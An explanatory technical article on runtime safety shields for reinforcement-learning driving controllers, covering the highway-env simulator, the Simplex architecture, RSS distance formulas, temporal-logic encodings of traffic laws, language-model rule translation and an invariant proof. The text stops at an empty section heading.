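# Runtime safety monitors that check an AI driver's actions against explicit rules in simulation

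## How a safety monitor sits between an AI driver and a simulated car

A runtime safety monitor is a separate program that checks an AI system's behaviour against written rules while the system is operating. In automated driving, the AI system is the controller, the software that picks the car's next action, and the rules cover things like the distance to the car in front. If the monitor can also block or change an action before the car carries it out, researchers call it a shield, or sometimes an enforcer.

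Many of the controllers in this research learned to drive by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. A designer can encourage safer driving by subtracting reward for every crash. But according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, a trained controller is still not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions, even when it always takes the action it has learned to rate highest. A shield leaves the controller unchanged and deals with each unsafe choice as it comes up.

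### One control cycle in highway-env

Much of the work uses highway-env, a simple open-source traffic simulator that the non-profit Farama Foundation maintains. According to the Farama Foundation's *Highway*, the highway task puts the ego car (the one the controller drives) on a straight road, by default with four lanes and 50 vehicles, for 40 seconds. The controller earns reward for driving fast and keeping right, and loses reward if it collides. The simulator updates the traffic 15 times a second, while the controller makes one decision a second. The interval between two decisions is the control cycle.

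At the start of each cycle, the controller receives a table of numbers with one row per car, and no camera image. EnvPool, a software library that includes a version of the task, lists the columns: whether a car is present, its position along and across the road, and its speed in both directions. The coordinates are relative to the ego car and scaled to run from roughly −1 to 1. *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, describes a shield that has to undo this scaling before it measures distances, because its safety distance is in metres. It also has to subtract a car's length from every gap, since the simulator gives the position of each car's centre.

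Next the AI driver proposes one of five actions: faster, slower, idle, lane left or lane right. Farama Foundation's *Actions* explains that these change a target speed or lane, and a built-in controller then works the throttle and steering to reach the target. Choosing "faster" is like pressing the plus button on a cruise control. An unavailable action, such as a lane change off the edge of the road, counts as idle.

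Then the shield applies its rules. Some shields predict where the proposed action would put the car and test that predicted situation. The shield of Bombarda and colleagues tests the car's current situation instead. On a single-lane road, if the gap to the car in front is at or below a calculated safety distance, the shield sends the car the action "slower", whatever the controller proposed. By design, this check does not run when no car is visible ahead or while the ego car is changing lanes.

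Finally, the simulator carries out the action the monitor passes on for the whole cycle, 15 steps by default, while the other cars keep reacting. If a car ahead brakes in the first half of the cycle and accelerates in the second, the ego car won't respond to either change until its next decision. At 25 metres per second, it travels 25 metres in a one-second cycle. Bombarda and colleagues ran half of their configurations at two decisions a second, which halves the cycle length.

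### Reporting and intervening

A monitor that only reports lets every action through and records which ones broke a rule. That is enough to find faults in a controller or count how often it breaks a rule. A shield, or enforcer, must detect an unsafe choice and also supply a safe one, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) explain in their survey of such methods, *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*.

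A shield that corrects the car's actions has to finish each check before the car needs its next action, whereas a monitor that only reports can check a recording later. The shield must also act early. Könighofer and colleagues observe that classical runtime checks examine what has happened so far and respond when it starts to break the rule, which may be too late for a physical system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge to avoid going over. A shield therefore needs some model of how the cars will move, and errors in that model can make its verdicts wrong.

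### Three ways to intervene

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning, and their paper describes the three forms of intervention used today. A single traffic situation can illustrate all three.

Suppose the ego car travels at 25 metres per second, 17 metres behind a car moving at a steady 20 metres per second. The controller ranks "faster" first, "idle" second and "slower" third. The rule requires the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) to be at least two seconds at the end of the one-second control cycle. For simplicity, "faster" and "slower" instantly change the ego car's speed by 5 metres per second.

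| Action | New speed (m/s) | Gap after one second (m) | Time to collision (s) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 30 | 7 | 0.7 | Reject |
| Idle | 25 | 12 | 2.4 | Pass |
| Slower | 20 | 17 | Infinite | Pass |

The first form removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses. The shield tests every action, removes "faster", and passes the controller a list containing "idle" and "slower". The controller picks "idle", which it ranks higher of the two. Alshiekh and colleagues call this preemptive shielding, though later authors mostly call it pre-shielding. It requires a controller that can choose from a restricted list. Several common learning algorithms have "masked" versions that can, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Without such a version, pre-shielding can be hard to add.

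In the second form, the controller chooses freely and the shield replaces a bad choice with a fallback action, usually braking. Here the controller proposes "faster", the rule rejects it, and the car receives "slower". The shield ignores the controller's second preference, even though "idle" would have satisfied the rule. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, count this as a drawback when the controller is a neural network. Conventional control software usually returns one action, so the shield can only overwrite it, but a network often returns a probability for every action, and a fallback shield discards that information. The advantage of a fallback shield is that it works with almost any controller, because it needs only the proposed action.

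In the third form, the controller submits its whole ranking, and the shield works down the list until an action passes. In the example, "faster" fails and "idle" passes, so the car holds its speed. FOMAAD's *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* describes a shield of this kind that Duong Dinh Tran and colleagues built for highway-env. Once it has the ranked list, the shield updates its model of the traffic from the latest observation. It then searches, one action at a time, for a course of events that would break the rule, and releases the first action for which it finds none. The two-second limit in the example comes from their work. Alshiekh and colleagues also allow the shield to choose a safe action that the controller did not list if every listed action fails.

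With a finished controller and a fixed ranking, removal and ranking lead to the same action, but removal has to check every action, while the ranked search in the example stops after two. The fallback leads to different driving. If the controller keeps proposing "faster", the fallback shield slows the car to 20, lets it return to 25 a second later (the gap is then 12 metres and the time to collision 2.4 seconds), and brakes it again the second after that. The ranked shield holds speed for one second, brakes once, and then follows at 12 metres. Both obey the rule throughout, but the fallback shield's repeated braking and accelerating would be unpleasant for passengers.

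Sometimes no action passes the monitor's check, and then no shield can offer a full guarantee. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists the practical remedies: loosening the requirement, applying a predefined action such as braking, or permitting only the least dangerous action available.

Shields can also run during training. If a shield overwrites actions, the controller may propose "faster" while the car does "slower", and the training program needs a rule for assigning the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options, which are to punish the rejected proposal or to credit it with whatever reward the replacement earned. With the second option, training gives the controller no incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Punishment discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that the finished controller will make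 none, so the shield has to stay on after training with either option.

### The Simplex architecture

The division of labour is older than reinforcement-learning cars. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addresses a problem in factories and defence systems, whose operators kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could halt everything. The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. This made upgrades difficult, because the vote cancelled any improvement made to only a minority of the copies, while upgrading the majority allowed a bug in the new version to take over the system.

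The Simplex architecture drops the requirement that the programs agree. It checks whether the physical system stays within its requirements under the new software, and switches to a trusted program when the system does not. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and to add any bugs they liked. They report that these changes could make the balancing better than the baseline but not worse.

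Simplex has three parts: an untrusted controller with high performance, a backup controller simple enough to verify, and a switch between them. The switch has to catch unrecoverable actions, which *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) defines as those that would lead, within one time step, to a state from which the backup can no longer guarantee safety. For a car, this means checking both that the next second will pass without a crash and that braking could still prevent a crash after that.

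Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and new to that aircraft, while its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had by then been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is unrestricted as long as the aircraft stays within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

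In the traditional version, the backup keeps control permanently after a switch. Newer designs, such as the one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), hand control back when the system is safe and stable again. A highway-env shield goes further by letting the controller try again in every control cycle.

Like Simplex, shields for reinforcement learning use a trusted component to check an untrusted controller, but they check individual actions and also work with controllers that are still learning. Alshiekh and colleagues took the idea of a shield from Bloem and others, who had proposed generating the trusted component automatically from a written specification and attaching it to a running system.

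*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, still builds its runtime layer around the older Simplex-style loop, which intervenes by shielding or switching.

### The controller as a black box

Sha gives a hospital patient as an example of an unverifiable component. After major surgery, a patient may press a button on an infusion pump to get more morphine. Too much morphine can kill, but the pump can still be safe because its safety need not depend on when the patient presses the button.

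Bombarda and colleagues treat the neural network controller as a black box. Their shield reads the observation that goes in and the action that comes out, and computes a replacement action from them. The check does not depend on the network's size, its training or how it chose the action. The controller needs no modification, so engineers can add a shield to one that was trained long ago, or swap the controller without rewriting the rules. The ranked form of the shield needs slightly more output from the controller, but still nothing from inside the network.

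The alternative to shielding is to prove that the network never outputs a forbidden action. Prebet and colleagues use both methods. The proof takes heavy computation, but a network that passes can drive without a monitor, which is useful where no obvious fallback exists. With a shield, safety depends instead on the rules, the observation and the traffic model being correct.

### Why the tests use simulation

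A simulated crash harms no one, so researchers can test a shield on a controller they know to be dangerous, and they can repeat the test. Bombarda and colleagues ran 24 configurations 50 times each, with and without their shield, on one ordinary PC. Each of the 1,200 drives lasted up to 100 simulated seconds, for a total of about 33 hours of simulated driving at most.

A simulator also holds the true state of the traffic, because it computes every car's position. It reports directly whether the ego car has crashed, so nobody has to reconstruct the event from sensor data. The controller and the shield may still receive less information. In Bombarda and colleagues' set-up, they receive data on only the four nearest cars ahead, up to a range of 200 metres.

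### The ABZ 2025 challenge

ABZ, a conference on formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software), set a shared task for its June 2025 meeting. Participants had to design a safety controller that keeps an AI-driven car from colliding on a single-lane or multi-lane highway. The simulator was highway-env, and a standard run lasted 40 simulated seconds. For each road layout, the organisers supplied two AI drivers, or agents, trained with deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. The base agent was penalised for collisions and rewarded for speed and keeping right, while the adversarial agent was rewarded for collisions, speed and frequent lane changes.

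## How safety rules are written so that a monitor can check them

The ABZ organisers asked for a controller that avoids collisions, but a shield needs a rule that takes effect well before a crash. The rule must use quantities that the monitor can compute from its observations, the simplest of which is distance.

### Distance rules

For the gap to the car in front, the organisers suggested a formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of safe driving that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. The formula assumes a bad moment. The front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car at first fails to react, even accelerates, and only then brakes. The RSS distance is the gap that still lets it stop in time. Bombarda and colleagues give it in this form:

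```
d = v_rear·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v_rear + a_max·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_front² / (2·b_max)
```

Here ρ is the reaction time in seconds, v_rear and v_front are the two cars' speeds, and a_max is the rear car's maximum acceleration before it reacts. The rear car then brakes at b_min, and the front car brakes at b_max. If the result is negative, as it can be when the front car is much faster, the required distance is zero.

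Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second and every acceleration and braking limit is 5 m/s².

| Term | What it measures | ρ = 1 s | ρ = 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_rear·ρ | Distance the rear car covers before reacting | 30 m | 15 m |
| ½·a_max·ρ² | Extra distance if it accelerates meanwhile | 2.5 m | 0.625 m |
| (v_rear + a_max·ρ)² / (2·b_min) | Its braking distance from the higher speed | 122.5 m | 105.625 m |
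| −v_front² / (2·b_max) | The front car's braking distance, subtracted | −90 m | −90 m |
| Total | Required gap | 65 m | 31.25 m |

In the ABZ set-up, the reaction time is the length of the control cycle, so if the controller decides twice a second instead of once, the gap that the shield enforces shrinks by slightly more than half.

Bombarda and colleagues make an exception for a car at its top speed, setting a_max to zero because the car can't accelerate. If 30 metres per second were the top speed, the one-second gap in the example would drop from 65 metres to 30. The full formula still applies to a car slightly below top speed, even though it could accelerate for only a fraction of the second, so that car needs about twice the gap. The researchers accept the larger gap because it is more cautious.

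They also wrote a more cautious rule, called "go super safe". It assumes that the ego car is at top speed and the car ahead is standing still, whatever their actual speeds. With the numbers above, that means a gap of 155 metres at all times. The rule needs no speed measurements, but it often makes the car brake in ordinary traffic.

A monitor can check a limit on time to collision (TTC) using only the gap and the closing speed, without assumptions about braking. FOMAAD describes a shield that applies a two-second TTC limit to every other vehicle. The shield's developers chose this limit to match a Japanese safety standard and United Nations guidelines on collision warnings, which treat two seconds as the boundary for emergency action.

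The TTC and RSS rules can require very different gaps. If the ego car drives at 30 metres per second behind a car doing 25, the TTC rule allows a gap of 10 metres, while the RSS formula with a one-second reaction time requires 92.5 metres. At equal speeds the TTC is infinite, so the TTC rule allows any gap. Suppose two cars are 5 metres apart, both at 30 metres per second, and the front one brakes at 5 m/s² for one second. The gap is then 2.5 metres and the TTC is half a second. The ego car has gone from the best possible score to a severe violation in a single control cycle, and a shield would have predicted this only if its model included the braking. The RSS formula already accounts for braking, but whether keeping the RSS distance prevents collisions has to be settled by mathematical proof.

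### If-then rules, and what happens when they disagree

A distance becomes a rule for a shield once someone attaches an action to it. Bombarda and colleagues wrote theirs in Asmeta, a set of tools for models made of if-then rules that all read the same state and act at the same moment. They have three goals for the multi-lane road, with one rule for each:

- If the gap to the car in front is at or below the RSS distance, send "slower".
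- If the gap is well above the RSS distance, for example 70% greater, send "faster".
- If the lane directly to the right is free, send "lane right".

When both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and the reaction time is one second, the brake rule applies to gaps of up to 65 metres and the speed-up rule to gaps of more than 110.5 metres. Neither applies in between. The two rules can never conflict, because no gap is both small enough to trigger the first and large enough to trigger the second.

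The keep-right rule can clash with either of them. If the gap is 50 metres and the right lane is free, the brake rule requires "slower" and the keep-right rule requires "lane right", but the simulator accepts only one action per cycle. Asmeta treats this as an error because the two rules write different values to the same variable. Bombarda and colleagues resolve it by changing the brake rule so that it applies only when the gap is too small and the right lane is not free. This in effect gives moving right a fixed priority over braking.

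That priority depends on how the model defines "free". The right lane is free if the ego car would observe no vehicle in front of it after moving over, so vehicles behind don't count. A car in the right lane could be 5 metres behind the ego car and approaching fast, and the lane would still count as free. The shield would then skip the braking and steer the ego car into the other car's path. Rewriting the rule alone could not have fixed this, because the observation lists only the four nearest cars ahead. The test is also needlessly strict about cars ahead, since a visible car 150 metres ahead in the right lane makes it "occupied".

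### From a traffic law to a formula

All of these rules can be checked against a snapshot of the traffic, but many traffic laws specify what must happen before or after something else. Researchers write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for time. The most common operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). Adding an interval to an operator can set a deadline, so F[0,3] means "at some point within the next three time steps".

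*Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) follows the standard method of breaking a law into statements of the form "when p, then q" and writing each as G(p → q). This formula means that at every moment of the drive, if the trigger p holds, the requirement q must hold too.

*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) applied temporal logic to a whole body of law, the Chinese regulations that implement the Road Traffic Safety Law. It provides a language for writing traffic laws as formulas and a tool that searches for simulated situations in which driving software breaks them. Article 38 covers traffic lights, and its clause on yellow lights is a good example of how a law is translated into a formula.

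The legal text states that on yellow, "vehicles that have crossed the stop line can continue to pass". This implies that vehicles that have not crossed it should stop, and that duty is the part to formalise.

The next step is to find predicates, statements that a computer can evaluate as true or false at each moment. The trigger needs four: the light ahead is yellow, a stop line is within 3.5 units of distance, the car has not yet reached the line, and the car is still in a numbered lane. The requirement needs only one, that the car is stopped, which Sun and colleagues define as a speed below 0.5 km/h.

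Then the predicates go into the recipe, with a deadline of three time steps:

```
G( (light is yellow AND stop line within 3.5 AND not at stop line AND lane number > 0)
     → F[0,3] (speed < 0.5) )
```

Sun and colleagues had to choose the distance, the speed and the deadline themselves, because none of these numbers comes from Article 38. They point out that most traffic laws leave such things to common sense or practice. Their translation also turns a permission into a requirement, since the article permits a car at the line to continue, but their companion formula requires it to be moving within two time steps. A car that hesitates at the line breaks the formula, although it has arguably done nothing the article forbids. Sun and colleagues regard this kind of violation as inefficient and rushing a yellow light as dangerous. LawBreaker therefore splits a formula into the different ways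 of breaking it and searches for each separately.

LawBreaker's formulas stay short because its predicates describe the road from the driver's point of view. Article 52 sets out who goes first at a junction without traffic lights, with separate provisions for traffic from the right, turning vehicles and oncoming vehicles. Sun and colleagues cover three of its four provisions by requiring the car to stop until no vehicle with priority is ahead. A single predicate checks for such a vehicle, so the code behind it has to decide which vehicle has priority, and a mistake there is much harder to spot than one in the formula.

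All 60 traffic-law articles examined constrain an automated car in some way. Of these, 57 could be written as formulas, but only 24 could be tested in the simulators of the time, mostly because the maps lacked features such as railway tracks. One of the three that could not be written as formulas is Article 65, which requires drivers to obey the instructions of ferry staff.

### Defining the predicates with proof

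In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues focus mainly on the predicates. They separate *codification*, which turns the legal text into a formula, from *concretisation*, which defines each predicate in terms of positions, speeds and accelerations. The team, which included legal researchers from the University of Würzburg, worked on the German rules for overtaking.

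| Legal requirement | Interpretation | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| On moving left to overtake, do not endanger following road users | Keep a safe distance to the vehicles behind in the fast lane | G(begin-overtaking → safe distance to rear) |
| Return to the right lane as soon as possible | Start to return exactly when the gap is large enough | G(merging ↔ safe-to-return) |
| Do not obstruct the road user being overtaken | Keep a safe distance to that vehicle while returning | G(finish-overtaking → safe distance to rear) |

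The double arrow in the second formula means that the two statements must always be either both true or both false, so a car breaks the rule if it returns too early or stays too long in the fast lane. The first formula includes a check for traffic behind the car, which the Asmeta keep-right rule lacks.

Rizaldi and colleagues consulted legal commentaries and rulings to define "endangered". According to these sources, an overtaking driver may cause a following car to slow down, as long as that car can do so safely and without colliding, so a safe distance is enough to avoid endangering it. The researchers define "overtaking" by four moments: the car touches the lane divider, is fully in the next lane, touches the divider again, and is fully back in its original lane.

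The researchers used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to make sure that the code matches these definitions. One theorem guarantees that whenever the code places a point inside a lane, the point lies within the lane's boundaries. Isabelle then generates the monitoring code from the checked definitions, which removes a class of programming errors. No theorem covers the step of translating "endangered" into "safe distance", which depends on the lawyers' judgment. The monitor is intended for analysing recordings from a car's black box after the event.

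### Measuring how close a car is to breaking a rule

A formula that is only true or false can't warn a shield that a drive is close to breaking a rule, so Sun and colleagues also compute a robustness value. This number is positive if the drive satisfies the rule and negative if the drive breaks it, and its size shows by how much.

Take the rule that speed must always stay below 80 km/h. At each moment the margin is 80 minus the speed, and "always" picks the worst moment. A drive that peaks at 72 km/h gets +8, and one that peaks at 85 gets −5. (Sun and colleagues use the second drive as an example and arrive at +5, because their tool hunts for violations and so scores the opposite of the rule.)

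The robustness value of an "eventually" rule is the largest margin at any time step the rule covers. For example, a rule might require a car to stop within three time steps, where stopping means getting below 0.5 km/h. If the car's speeds from step 0 to step 3 are 12, 6, 2 and 0 km/h, the margins are −11.5, −5.5, −1.5 and +0.5, so the robustness value is +0.5. If the car's lowest speed had been 3 km/h, the value would be −2.5. When rules are combined, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

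A shield can intervene when the value falls below a chosen margin, before it turns negative. The enforcement tool REDriver works this way, and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) compare their own monitor with it in *ProbGuard*. The stopping rule above can never score higher than +0.5, while a stationary car scores +80 on the speed limit, so the same margin won't suit both rules unless someone rescales their values. The same problem arises when "and" joins a distance rule to a speed rule, because the result is the smaller of the two values, which may be in metres at one moment and in km/h at the next.

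### Turning a deadline into a countdown

The shields in highway-env check one action at a time using the current state. A rule such as "stop within K steps" also depends on when the light changed, which the current traffic doesn't show, so Wang and colleagues add a small memory to the state.

Their construction covers rules of the form G(trigger → F[0,K] response), which includes many of LawBreaker's formulas. The memory is at first idle. When the trigger occurs and the car hasn't yet responded, a countdown starts at K. Each further cycle without the response lowers it by one. The response returns the memory to idle, and if the countdown runs out, the memory enters a violation state that it never leaves. Here is a car that must stop within three cycles of seeing a yellow light:

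| Cycle | Yellow light and stop line ahead | Car stopped | Memory after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | Idle |
| 1 | Yes | No | 3 cycles left |
| 2 | Yes | No | 2 cycles left |
| 3 | Yes | No | 1 cycle left |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Idle |

The monitor can now check the rule about time by confirming at each moment that the memory is not in the violation state. A single counter is enough even if the trigger keeps recurring, because the oldest requirement to stop has the earliest deadline and one stop satisfies them all.

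A counter can easily allow one cycle more than the formula does. In Wang and colleagues' definition, the memory enters the violation state only if another cycle passes without a response after the counter has reached zero. The monitor would therefore report no violation for a car that first stopped in cycle 5, although the formula's deadline was cycle 4. The extra cycle hardly matters for their yellow-light rule, which allows 100 cycles of a tenth of a second each, but it adds 50% to the two cycles allowed by their rule on stopping at a red light at close range.

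The countdown also does not ensure that the car can still fulfil the duty it records. A car at 15 metres per second that brakes at 5 m/s² needs three seconds to stop, or 30 of these cycles. If it is still at that speed with 20 cycles left, it can no longer avoid a violation, but the memory still shows the duty as pending. To act in time, a shield has to combine the countdown with a prediction of the car's motion.

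To check some laws, a monitor must keep track of what the car did earlier. Liu and colleagues formalise a Chinese overtaking rule under which a car may return to its lane only after its right indicator has been on for at least three seconds and it has a safe distance to the car it passed. A monitor can check the three seconds with a clock that runs while the indicator is on. In *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021) found that the UK Highway Code has rules that depend on earlier actions and rules that depend on later ones. In one of their examples, a car that crosses into a motorway exit must have been indicating for the previous five seconds. In another, a car that starts indicating must take the exit within a set time.

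### What resists translation

The most common obstacle is that the law contains no number. German law, according to Rizaldi and colleagues, sets no fixed safe distance. It requires that a following vehicle be able to stop behind the one in front after an unexpected emergency brake, and the distance needed depends on the road surface and both speeds. The RSS formula expresses much the same idea, but the designer has to supply the braking limits. In the example with both cars at 30 metres per second and a one-second response time, the required gap rises from 65 metres to about 129 if the designer assumes that the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8, instead of 5 for both. Liu and colleagues suggest taking such values from experts or from driving statistics. Either way, the designer's choices partly determine the rule. LawBreaker allows three time steps for stopping at a yellow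 light and *ProbGuard* allows ten seconds, though two of the same researchers worked on both.

Other rules depend on facts that no sensor measures. Harper and colleagues note that many checks require information about the car's intended actions. For instance, a monitor can't detect a misleading indicator signal without data on whether the car is planning to turn.

Exceptions cause subtler problems. Under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a vehicle may not pass the stop line on amber unless it is too close to stop safely. Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, base their monitor on the shortest distance in which the car can stop safely and the longest distance from which it can get across before the light turns red. At 20 metres per second, with gentle braking at 2.5 m/s² and three seconds of amber,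 these would be 80 and 60 metres. A car at 80 metres brakes gently, and one within 60 metres drives on. If the car is between those distances, in what traffic engineers call the dilemma zone, the formula requires emergency braking.

A car in the dilemma zone is by definition too close to stop safely, and the convention lets a car proceed in that case, so the formula is stricter than the law. The stricter rule makes some sense, because a car that carried on from 70 metres would reach the line half a second after the light turned red. But a hard stop can also be dangerous if another vehicle is following closely, and the convention allows for that.

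In the same monitor, the code differs from the formula it implements. The formula for gentle braking applies when the distance to the line *equals* the safe stopping distance. A car at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so a monitor that checks ten times a second could easily miss the exact point. The program sensibly uses an inequality with a tolerance instead, but a proof about the formula would then no longer apply to the program.

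### Ranking rules that conflict

The law ranks some of its rules. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) explains that in the UK Highway Code, a police officer's directions override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. When two "should" recommendations conflict, the car may follow either or neither.

A fixed order of this kind, like the Asmeta priority, determines which rule takes precedence. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced a more general approach, called rulebooks. A rulebook ranks the rules and uses the ranking to compare whole trajectories, the paths a car might take over the next few seconds. In one of the paper's examples, a fast-moving car finds an obstacle ahead and has no time to stop. One trajectory ends in a collision, and the other avoids it by committing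 an infraction. The car takes the second when the collision rule is ranked higher.

Two rules in a rulebook may also be equally important, or have no order between them. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) relates this to two older methods, weighted penalties and strict ranking. Adding up weighted penalties amounts to treating all the rules as equally important, so enough comfort could in principle outweigh a little danger, which a strict ranking prevents.

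It is reasonable to leave two rules unordered when nobody has settled which matters more, but the car may then have no way to choose between two trajectories. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) avoids this by sorting all rules into classes and ranking every class. If the highest-ranked rules that two trajectories break are in the same class, the trajectory with the smaller worst violation is preferred. Such a ranking is most useful to a shield when every available action breaks a rule, because a program can permit the least dangerous action only if someone has defined what counts as less dangerous.

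### Drafting formal rules with language models

Translating laws by hand is slow, so several groups have tried using large language models. The 2025 review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* reports that an earlier system, TR2MTL, used GPT-4 to translate traffic rules into temporal logic with about 73% accuracy. Work from 2026 uses newer models and longer legal texts, and the error rates remain substantial.

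The hardest test is in *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026), which used 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, averaging 273 words each. Four generators (two models at two settings each) wrote a temporal-logic formula for every section. All four formulas had the same meaning for only 25% of the sections, compared with 87% for a set of short robot instructions. The system then looks for sequences of events on which the formulas give different verdicts, asks a language model which verdict fits the law, and has the generators revise their formulas. After this, 89 of the 106 formulas that the researchers reviewed passed a check by human raters. The check was light because raters saw only one sequence that broke each formula and decided whether it also broke the law, so a formula could pass and still be wrong about every other sequence.

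In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tried to check translations of rules into logic without human raters. A model turns a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English, and formalises that English again. A solver then checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. On 150 Texas traffic rules, the two versions were equivalent for 44.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 61.3% with GPT-5.2. Up to three rounds of repair raised these rates to 85.3% for Claude, and to 90.7% for GPT-5.2 with Claude locating the errors.

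However, two matching translations can both be wrong, because a condition the model drops from the first will also be missing from the second. After this repair, a separate automatic comparison of the English texts flagged roughly 9 to 14% of the matching traffic rules. The rules that no method could repair included many of the kinds that trouble human translators, such as exceptions and limits that depend on another condition. Amrollahi and colleagues advise against using the output in safety-critical systems unless an independent expert has reviewed it.

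A correct formula also does harm if the monitor applies it in the wrong place. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, had a small model, Qwen3-8B, match 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law to the road and traffic conditions in which they apply. With plain prompting, the model found 96% of the correct matches, but only 19% of the matches it proposed were correct. For example, it tended to assign any provision that mentioned traffic lights to intersections and crosswalks. A shield built on such matches would keep intervening over rules that don't apply. Training the model on a structured catalogue of traffic situations raised the share of proposed matches that were correct to 76%, and the model still found almost as many of the correct matches.

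In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) examined the individual mistakes GPT-4.1, already an old model by then, made when translating legal rules into programs in the logic language Prolog. It translated between 55% and 75% of 20 rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line correctly, depending on the prompt. Some mistakes were logical errors, such as writing "and" for "or" in a rule about lanes marked for going straight or turning left, and stronger models should make fewer of these. The model also tended to turn "safe distance" into a predicate of that name with no number attached, and it did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules takes priority. Zin and colleagues conclude that the missing numbers have to come from outside the text, from policy or from measurements.

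## What mathematical proofs show about checking one action at a time

A correctly written rule can still take effect too late. Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and is 115 metres from a stopped vehicle in its lane. The controller proposes "idle", and the shield rejects an action only if it would cause a collision within the next one-second control cycle. Idling for a second covers 30 metres without a collision, so the shield allows it. But then 85 metres remain, and the car needs 90 to stop. Even if it brakes at once, it hits the vehicle at about 7 m/s.

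If the controller keeps proposing "idle", this check first rejects it when 25 metres remain. Braking from there only reduces the impact speed to about 25 metres per second. The two-second TTC limit would also allow the first "idle", because covering 85 metres at 30 metres per second takes 2.8 seconds. Behind a stopped vehicle, a TTC of two seconds leaves enough room to brake only at speeds below 20 metres per second.

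The car with 85 metres left is in an inevitable collision state, meaning that every trajectory it could follow ends in a collision. The term comes from Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states. A step towards safer robots?* (2003). Whether a collision is inevitable depends on how the vehicle can move and how the obstacles move. If the lane alongside were free, the same car might still avoid the collision by steering.

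*The region of inevitable collision* gives the extreme example of a vehicle 2 metres from a wall at 100 km/h. At low speeds, the states in which a collision is unavoidable lie close to the obstacle, but the region they form grows rapidly with speed. For a car that brakes at 5 m/s² and can't steer away, the region extends 2.5 metres from the obstacle at 5 m/s and 90 metres at 30 m/s.

The exact set of inevitable collision states is difficult to compute. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations are either overly conservative or fail to give proper guarantees. A shield doesn't need the exact set as long as it keeps the car in states known to be outside it.

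### Checking that the fallback still works

The fix is to accept an action only if the fallback could still prevent a crash afterwards. If the fallback is braking, the car must have more than 90 metres left after idling for a second, so the shield accepts "idle" only when the obstacle is more than 120 metres away. At 115 metres, the shield rejects "idle" and brakes. One second later, the car is moving at 25 metres per second with 87.5 metres left. It needs 62.5 metres to stop, so it stops 25 metres short of the obstacle.

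This check looks only one cycle ahead, like the faulty one, yet it protects a drive of any length. The condition "the gap is greater than the braking distance" is an invariant, which means that once it is true, it stays true as long as every action passes the check. The argument is a proof by induction:

1. The condition is true when the drive starts.
2. If it is true at the start of a cycle and the proposed action passes, it is true at the end of the cycle, because that is what the shield checked.
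3. If the proposed action fails, the shield brakes. A car that had room to stop and has been braking ever since still has room to stop, so the condition is again true at the end of the cycle.

The condition therefore holds after the first cycle and, by the same reasoning, after every later one. The gap is never zero while the condition holds, so the car never hits the obstacle. The third step also means that the shield always has at least one acceptable action, which is braking.

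The check is sometimes unnecessarily cautious because it tests only one fallback. It rejects "idle" at 115 metres even if the car could have changed lanes a second later.

### The theorem for one car behind another

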